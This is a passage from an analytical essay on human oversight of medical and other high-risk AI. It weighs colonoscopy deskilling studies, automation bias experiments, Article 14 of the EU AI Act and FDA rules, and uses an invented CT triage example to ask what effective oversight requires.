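The case for leaving decisions to the AI is weaker for language models. CheXpert gives a probability for each item on a fixed list, which a hospital can compare with outcomes and use to set a threshold. A language model's written answer has no built-in probability, and it may change with the wording of the question. Written cases also favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. On a ward, the doctor still has to do that, and can go back to the patient when the model's answer doesn't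 fit. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their advice to work next to AI rather than with it may not apply to generative models.

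## Colonoscopy: do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

The experiments with mammograms and chest X-rays measured how doctors perform while they can see the software's output, but not whether working with AI makes them worse when it is off. The first evidence on that question from real patients came from colonoscopy. In 2025, a Polish study reported that experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Larger studies in Japan and Norway have found no such fall.

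### What the doctor and the software look for

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, a benign type that can develop into cancer. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

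The software analyses the live video and highlights anything that looks like a polyp, for example with a green box (Michigan Public, 2025). The doctor decides whether the growth is real and whether to remove it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not.

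Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening, Diagnosis and Treatment* cites a study by Corley and colleagues in which each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 percent lower risk of cancer and a 5 percent lower risk of fatal cancer. In a Dutch analysis of 420,356 colonoscopies, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, patients whose doctors were outside the top fifth for detection had roughly two to three times the risk of cancer more than four years after the examination, compared with patients of doctors in the top fifth.

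### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. The researchers compared about three months before the introduction with three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place.

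| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Per 1,000 unaided examinations, doctors found adenomas in 284 patients before AI was introduced and 224 after. The difference is 60 patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 105.

If Corley's figure applied directly, a fall of six points would mean about 20 percent more cancers. The Dutch programme recorded about 4.4 cancers a year for every 10,000 people examined, so 20 percent more would be about one extra case a year per 10,000. But the doctors in the Polish study found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), and these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer. This is only mildly reassuring, because they found too few to rule out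 a rise or fall of about half.

Corley's figure also comes from comparing doctors with one another. A doctor who inspects the bowel carefully finds more adenomas of every kind, so the detection rate partly measures how carefully a doctor looks. The Polish doctors' patients may well have been at greater risk if the doctors searched less carefully when AI was off, but nobody was harmed if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas.

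### Did the patients change?

Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI, and the results with AI on give reason to suspect that the patients differed. A randomised trial of the same software had found that it raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms, which would have lifted the Polish rate from 28 to about 34 percent. But doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but the low figure suggests that something reduced detection whether the software was on or off. Doctors may have become less attentive in general, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

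Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed appointments for patients waiting for a colonoscopy for other reasons. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they adjusted for age only by splitting patients into two groups at 60, and the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37 percent of cases.

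Workload may have changed too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could therefore have missed more. But the study didn't count the screening examinations that stopped in January, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the first period. Such similar numbers suggest the researchers may have collected about 200 from each centre, in which case the increase would be weak evidence of a heavier workload. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't describe in detail how patients were selected.

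The fall was also uneven, at 12.1 points in the centre that started with the highest rate and 0.8 in the one that started with the lowest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually good three months is likely to do worse in the next three. But regression doesn't explain why the rate fell at all four centres. Among the doctors, the five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could be due to chance. I see no good reason to think sex matters here, but the split shows that a few doctors could account for most of the result.

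### A change of habit or a loss of ability?

If the fall is real, AI could have caused it in several ways. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the software's marker instead of searching systematically. But Troya's team found this reduction while the software was running. To explain the Polish result, doctors would have to keep searching less even when they knew no marker would appear.

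In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may put less effort into looking for them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. This makes sense with AI on, but when it is off, nothing makes up for the reduced effort to find polyps.

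All of these are changes in what doctors do, and they could happen within weeks. A loss of ability would mean that a doctor who searches as carefully as before no longer recognises an adenoma on the screen. Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose that ability in three months. The doctors also kept practising without AI, in 47 percent of their later examinations, so Bainbridge's argument that skill fades without use fits them poorly.

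Aviation research gives some idea of which skills are most at risk. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

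Manual control can fade too. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016). Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew an approach by hand less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. By analogy, doctors will probably keep their skill at steering the tube, because they do it in every examination. Their skill at noticing faint growths is more vulnerable, because the software does part of that task.

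A study could separate habit from ability in three ways:

- **Recorded examinations.** Doctors would look for known adenomas in the same set of videos, or in matched sets, before and after a period with AI. If they did as well as before on the videos but found fewer adenomas in patients, their habits had probably changed.
- **Behaviour with AI off.** Researchers would record eye movements and withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the tube back. The Polish study had no data on either.
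- **Recovery.** Researchers would remove the AI and keep measuring. A habit should recover quickly, especially after a reminder to search carefully, while a lost ability would need practice.

Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the Polish team couldn't test whether doctors' performance recovered, because the mix of patients changed again (*Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy*). He said it was unknown whether doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently.

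### The evidence from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on characteristics such as age and sex. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the AI was installed got better at unaided examinations. Those who had found them in fewer than 25 percent showed no significant change.

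This is much longer than three months, but the study had no group that never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and this ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that developers of the software were on the research team.

Two letters in February 2026 disputed what the Japanese results meant for patients. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more serious disease without AI. Invasive cancers made up 1.8 percent of findings without AI and 0.7 percent with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups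 of patients had probably differed in ways that matching didn't correct.

The counts weaken part of the objection. With 2,356 patients in each group, doctors found nearly as many high-grade adenomas with AI (72) as without it (79). The percentages differ more (3.0 and 4.6) because they appear to be shares of all the growths found, and AI adds many small ones. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, at 16 with AI and 31 without it. Hidden differences between patients seem a more likely cause than doctors missing a 2-centimetre tumour, but such differences could also explain the Polish result.

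In the newest study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors performed 5,013 examinations in all. The figures below are the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
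|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for who did each examination, because several of those with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. The trial therefore gives no clear sign that the less experienced doctors lost skill or learned from the software.

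The trial doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall of about 5 points. AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also counted polyps by size rather than adenomas confirmed in the laboratory, so a loss confined to smaller growths wouldn't show up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the results could also be reconciled if doctors do worse while switching between AI and no AI, then recover once AI is permanently removed. That would point to habit. But the Japanese doctors also switched for three years without getting worse, so switching can't be the whole explanation.

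Yuichi Mori, a University of Oslo researcher who worked on all three studies, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that more research is needed to confirm the effect. I think the evidence so far supports a possible short-term change in how some doctors search, but gives little reason to believe that experienced doctors quickly lose the ability to recognise adenomas.

### What could protect the skill

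Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work without the AI, in routine practice or in a simulator, and that their performance be checked separately with and without it. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures prevents deskilling in colonoscopy. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution" for now.

The Polish study raises doubt about whether scheduling unaided work would preserve doctors' skill. Its doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more than a hospital would probably schedule, and their detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided practice alone wasn't enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need to know how well they are doing when they work without AI.

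Doctors working without AI also find adenomas in fewer patients. Based on the meta-analysis, a clinic that turned AI off for one in ten examinations would find them in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Most of the missed adenomas would probably be tiny. In a 2026 randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI mainly helped doctors find more very small adenomas and made little difference to how many advanced ones they found.

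Practice on recorded examinations puts no patient at risk, and doctors can learn immediately what they missed because the trainer knows where the adenomas are. But it may do less for their habits, because a doctor who knows that a video contains adenomas will search harder than at the end of a full day of examinations. The copilots of flight 447 had similarly rehearsed a failure that they knew was coming in training.

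Monitoring unaided detection would at least reveal a problem, but it needs many examinations. A doctor whose true rate is 28 percent could score from about 20 to 37 percent in 100 examinations by chance, so a fall of six points would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. A clinic would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before and 800 after to be likely to detect it. The clinic could pool its doctors' results to reach that number and use the recorded examinations to check individuals.

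### Does a lost skill matter if the AI is always there?

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. Since the stethoscope arrived, for example, few doctors have needed their predecessors' methods of examining the heart. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

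The benefit of AI is also fairly well established, at least for finding adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that earlier trials had exaggerated this benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups might have lost skill by using AI on other patients. A study of US veterans' hospitals largely avoids this problem by comparing 42 sites that received AI with 97 that did not. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent without it, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The veterans' health system has since decided to buy the software for all its sites. If AI prevents enough cancers, patients could benefit overall even if their doctors became worse at working without it. But no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging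 the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

The objection also depends on the AI staying available. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, says cyber-attacks or IT failures could cut off access. A hospital may also stop using it, as Zhou's unit at Stanford did after trying AI for three months and seeing no improvement. Lenharo describes accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

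Even when the software is running, the doctor still has to expose the folds of the bowel, because the software can mark only what the camera shows. In the veterans' study, it didn't significantly improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, says in Rosenbluth's article that an algorithm's performance can change as the world changes, so people have to keep checking it. Chehade's surgeons, by contrast, didn't have to supervise the technique that replaced their old skill. A doctor who can no longer spot polyps unaided is less able to notice that the software has begun to miss them. Radiologists already tend to overlook cancers that their software doesn't mark.

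The case for preserving the skill is strongest for trainees, who may never acquire it. An editorial on the veterans' study, reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until the AI is removed. The Polish and Japanese studies can't show whether this happens, because neither included beginners. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used the software.

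## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include most software that reads medical scans. Article 14 lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, including staying aware of automation bias. The duty does not apply yet, because in July 2026 lawmakers postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

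The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. With mammography software, the provider is usually a company and the deployer a hospital.

### What the article requires

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs, and the 2026 amendments left them unchanged.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The article does not define "effectively", and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as effective oversight.

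Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A software company could leave much of the oversight to the hospital, for example by specifying that two radiologists read certain scans.

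Paragraph 4 contains the list. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
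- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, which seems to protect people very little. Warning radiologists about the limits of AI hardly reduced its influence on them. The clause on stopping the system has a different weakness, because stopping is safe only if people can do the work without the system. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot switched itself off as designed, but the crew then failed to control the aircraft by hand.

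Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes, as with two remote agents looking at the same picture of a school bus. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

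### What the deployer must do

A hospital or employer has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

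The terms "authority" and "support" are useful additions to Article 14, because a nurse who can technically override an alert may still lack the standing or time to do so. But the article sets no staffing level and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to weaken a separate duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support this knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The stricter requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains.

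### Which systems, and from when

| System | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical devices that need an outside assessment | Yes, under current law | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | No, vehicle approval rules apply | No date |

The requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hospital could therefore buy a scan-reading program in 2029 that has never had to satisfy Article 14.

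The Act lists cars separately, in Section B of Annex I, along with aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. EU lawmakers are supposed to add requirements matching those for high-risk AI to the rules for each of these sectors "in due course". Until they do, a Level 3 car follows UN Regulation 157, which requires takeover requests and an automatic stop. Article 14 would not apply directly to a Level 2 car like the two Fords either.

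Medical devices are in Section A, so their makers must satisfy both the AI Act and the device laws, though this may change. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, says the European Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into device law during the 2026 negotiations, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, and can then limit overlapping requirements, including those in Article 14.

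A second bill, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, goes further by moving medical devices to Section B. They would be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission wrote new ones for them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee backed removing the overlap by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the Council. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing bodies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would lose some business if device makers needed fewer outside tests.

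### A tool that ranks emergency scans

In an invented example of what compliance could look like, a hospital performs 10,000 emergency CT scans of the head each year, and 500 of them show bleeding in the brain. An AI tool labels each scan urgent or routine. Radiologists read urgent scans within ten minutes and routine ones after two hours on average. The tool labels 450 of the scans with bleeding urgent and 50 routine. The radiologist on duty is the overseer and can move any scan up the list or switch the tool off.

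For each ability in Article 14, an assessor could accept a document or ask for evidence of what people do.

| Ability | Enough to match the wording | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A manual and a signed training form | Radiologists can predict which bleeds the tool tends to miss; the hospital tracks missed bleeds each month |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A yearly slide or an on-screen warning | A test with wrong labels planted among right ones |
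| Interpret | A note explaining the labels | Staff know how many "routine" scans contain a bleed |
| Override | A button that moves a scan up | Records of how often staff use it, how quickly, and whether they were right |
| Stop | A switch | A timed drill on a night shift, with staff returning to the usual order of reading |

The hospital could have everything in the middle column and still correct almost none of the tool's mistakes. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, so the harm comes from delay. To catch a wrong label in time, the overseer would have to open routine scans before their turn, which would defeat the purpose of ranking them. The overseer might do this only when a doctor phones about a patient who is getting worse. If that happens for 5 of the 50 mislabelled bleeds, the other 45 are still read late.

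The overseer would then have left 9,995 of 10,000 labels unchanged. This agreement rate of 99.95 percent does not prove that the tool is good, since the rate would be even higher if the radiologist never checked anything. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, makes a related distinction between documenting that oversight occurred and showing what it looked like. It asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw and which version of the model was running. The legal minimum for keeping logs is also six months, so a hospital that kept them no longer than required would be about to delete them.

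A simulation would be more informative. The assessor could add 40 old scans with known bleeds to a practice list, label them all routine, and count how many the radiologists moved up in time. If they moved four, the true rate would probably lie between 3 and 24 percent. Even 24 percent is too low to count the overseer as a safeguard against wrong labels.

The hospital might still be right to use the tool. Of the 500 patients with a bleed, 450 get a reading within ten minutes instead of waiting their turn. The other 50 may wait somewhat longer, because urgent scans keep moving ahead of theirs. A limit on how long any scan can wait would protect them even if nobody noticed an error. Such a limit isn't human oversight, but it would probably help more than another training course.

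The date from which the rules apply to such a tool is not entirely clear. Its status as a medical device suggests August 2028, but Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, which suggests December 2027. The amended Act specifies which assessment procedure applies to a system in both groups, but does not expressly set the date.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made solely by machine, some required that staff be free to overrule the machine, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

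Green cites evidence that people are generally poor at judging an algorithm's output and at deciding when to overrule it, and argues that a policy relying on them to do so offers a false sense of security. Such a policy can also legitimise a flawed system, because an agency that might have rejected an inaccurate tool can adopt it on the grounds that a person will check the results. When the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, whom Elish would call a moral crumple zone.

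Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. In the CT example, the hospital would have to run something like the 40-scan test before buying the tool. If the test went badly, the hospital would have to stop describing the radiologist as a safeguard against wrong labels.

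### Do overseers catch discriminatory output?

Experiments since then have mostly supported Green's premise. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's own research centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still affected the result. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that professionals needed guidance on when to override the AI.

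In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. People with no AI, or an unbiased one, picked each group at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

Both studies used simulated decisions, and mistakes were especially hard to notice in the second because no single choice between equally good candidates is wrong. But real discrimination is often hard to spot for the same reason. Suppose an AI recommends loans for 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another that is just as creditworthy. A loan officer who sees ten applicants from each group would expect about six approvals in the first and five in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. A bank with 2,000 applicants from each would expect about 1,200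 and 1,000, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Because the bank can detect a bias that the officer can't, the deployer's duty to monitor the system may matter more here than the overseer's power to override it.

Doctors also struggle when a system is biased in a way they could in principle detect. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell from 73 percent without a model to about 62 percent with a deliberately biased one. One such model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray had supposedly influenced the model did not help significantly.

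*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) provides evidence on the other side. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Although nobody had told the staff about the fault, they were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The radiologist in the CT example has no comparable information until reaching the scan in the queue.

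This suggests a more limited conclusion than Green's. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 covers power well and information fairly well. It covers self-control only through the clause on awareness, and doesn't mention intentions, where the professionals in Gaudeul's interviews fell short.

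Defenders of the Act can also point out that providers must separately meet requirements on accuracy and risk management, so they can't sell a bad system just because someone is watching it. Paragraph 2 of Article 14 supports this reading, since it presents oversight as a response to the risks that remain despite those requirements. Green's worry still applies to those risks, because a provider must decide how much of them to leave to the overseer, and the Act doesn't expressly require it to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

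Another defence is that overseers do more than correct individual errors. A radiologist who misses most wrong labels would still notice if the tool labelled every scan routine, and could switch it off. A person turned down for a loan may want somebody to appeal to, even if appeals rarely change the outcome. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but not to rely on that person to catch individual errors.

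### The American approach to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule on human oversight. It regulates medical software as a device, and its device review considers how people use the software.

Under a 2016 US law, decision-support software for doctors is not regulated as a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports a health professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The last condition is close to Article 14's clause on interpretation. In the United States, however, adequate human review can take software out of regulation, whereas in Europe it is a duty for software that the law already covers.

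In the 2022 version of its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA warned that the risk of automation bias rises when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when a doctor has too little time to consider other information. It therefore treated alarms for emergencies such as sepsis and stroke as devices. In a January 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed its position on single answers, saying it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Urgency remains a reason to regulate, because a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for the advice.

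The CT tool would be a device in any case, because it analyses images. Under the FDA's rule, software that prioritises scans must not remove cases from the reading queue, and the normal standard of care remains the default for every case. This keeps a doctor reading each scan but, as in the invented hospital, doesn't prevent delays to scans the software ranks too low.

For devices whose misuse could cause serious harm, the FDA also expects human factors testing. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each group of users carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. That is closer to what Green wants than a signed training form, because somebody observes what users do. But 15 people are enough to find only common problems. If one user in ten would make a dangerous mistake,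 there is a 21 percent chance that none of the 15 would make it. The guidance also does not specifically call for tests with wrong AI output, so a manufacturer could show that doctors read the display correctly without testing whether they would notice a wrong output.

European device law already requires makers to reduce the risk of user error, so the EU and US systems differ less on product design than Article 14 alone would suggest. They differ more on what happens after the sale. Article 26 governs whom a hospital puts in charge of an AI system and how it supports them, while the FDA mainly regulates manufacturers and sets no such rules for hospitals.

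### Standards that are still missing

Article 14 is too general to test against directly, so the EU relies on technical standards to fill in the details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105.

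The 2026 amendments cite late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the extra time was partly meant to let companies see the standards before they had to comply. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as those for medical devices.

In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued its own guideline on Article 14. Makers of medical devices can also use IEC 62366-1, an established standard for finding and reducing user errors, though it covers all medical devices and is not specific to AI. For the CT tool, a new standard would be most useful if it required a test with planted errors and set a minimum share that overseers must catch. Without that requirement, one assessor could accept the hospital's signed training forms while another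 asked for the 40-scan simulation, and both could say they had applied Article 14.
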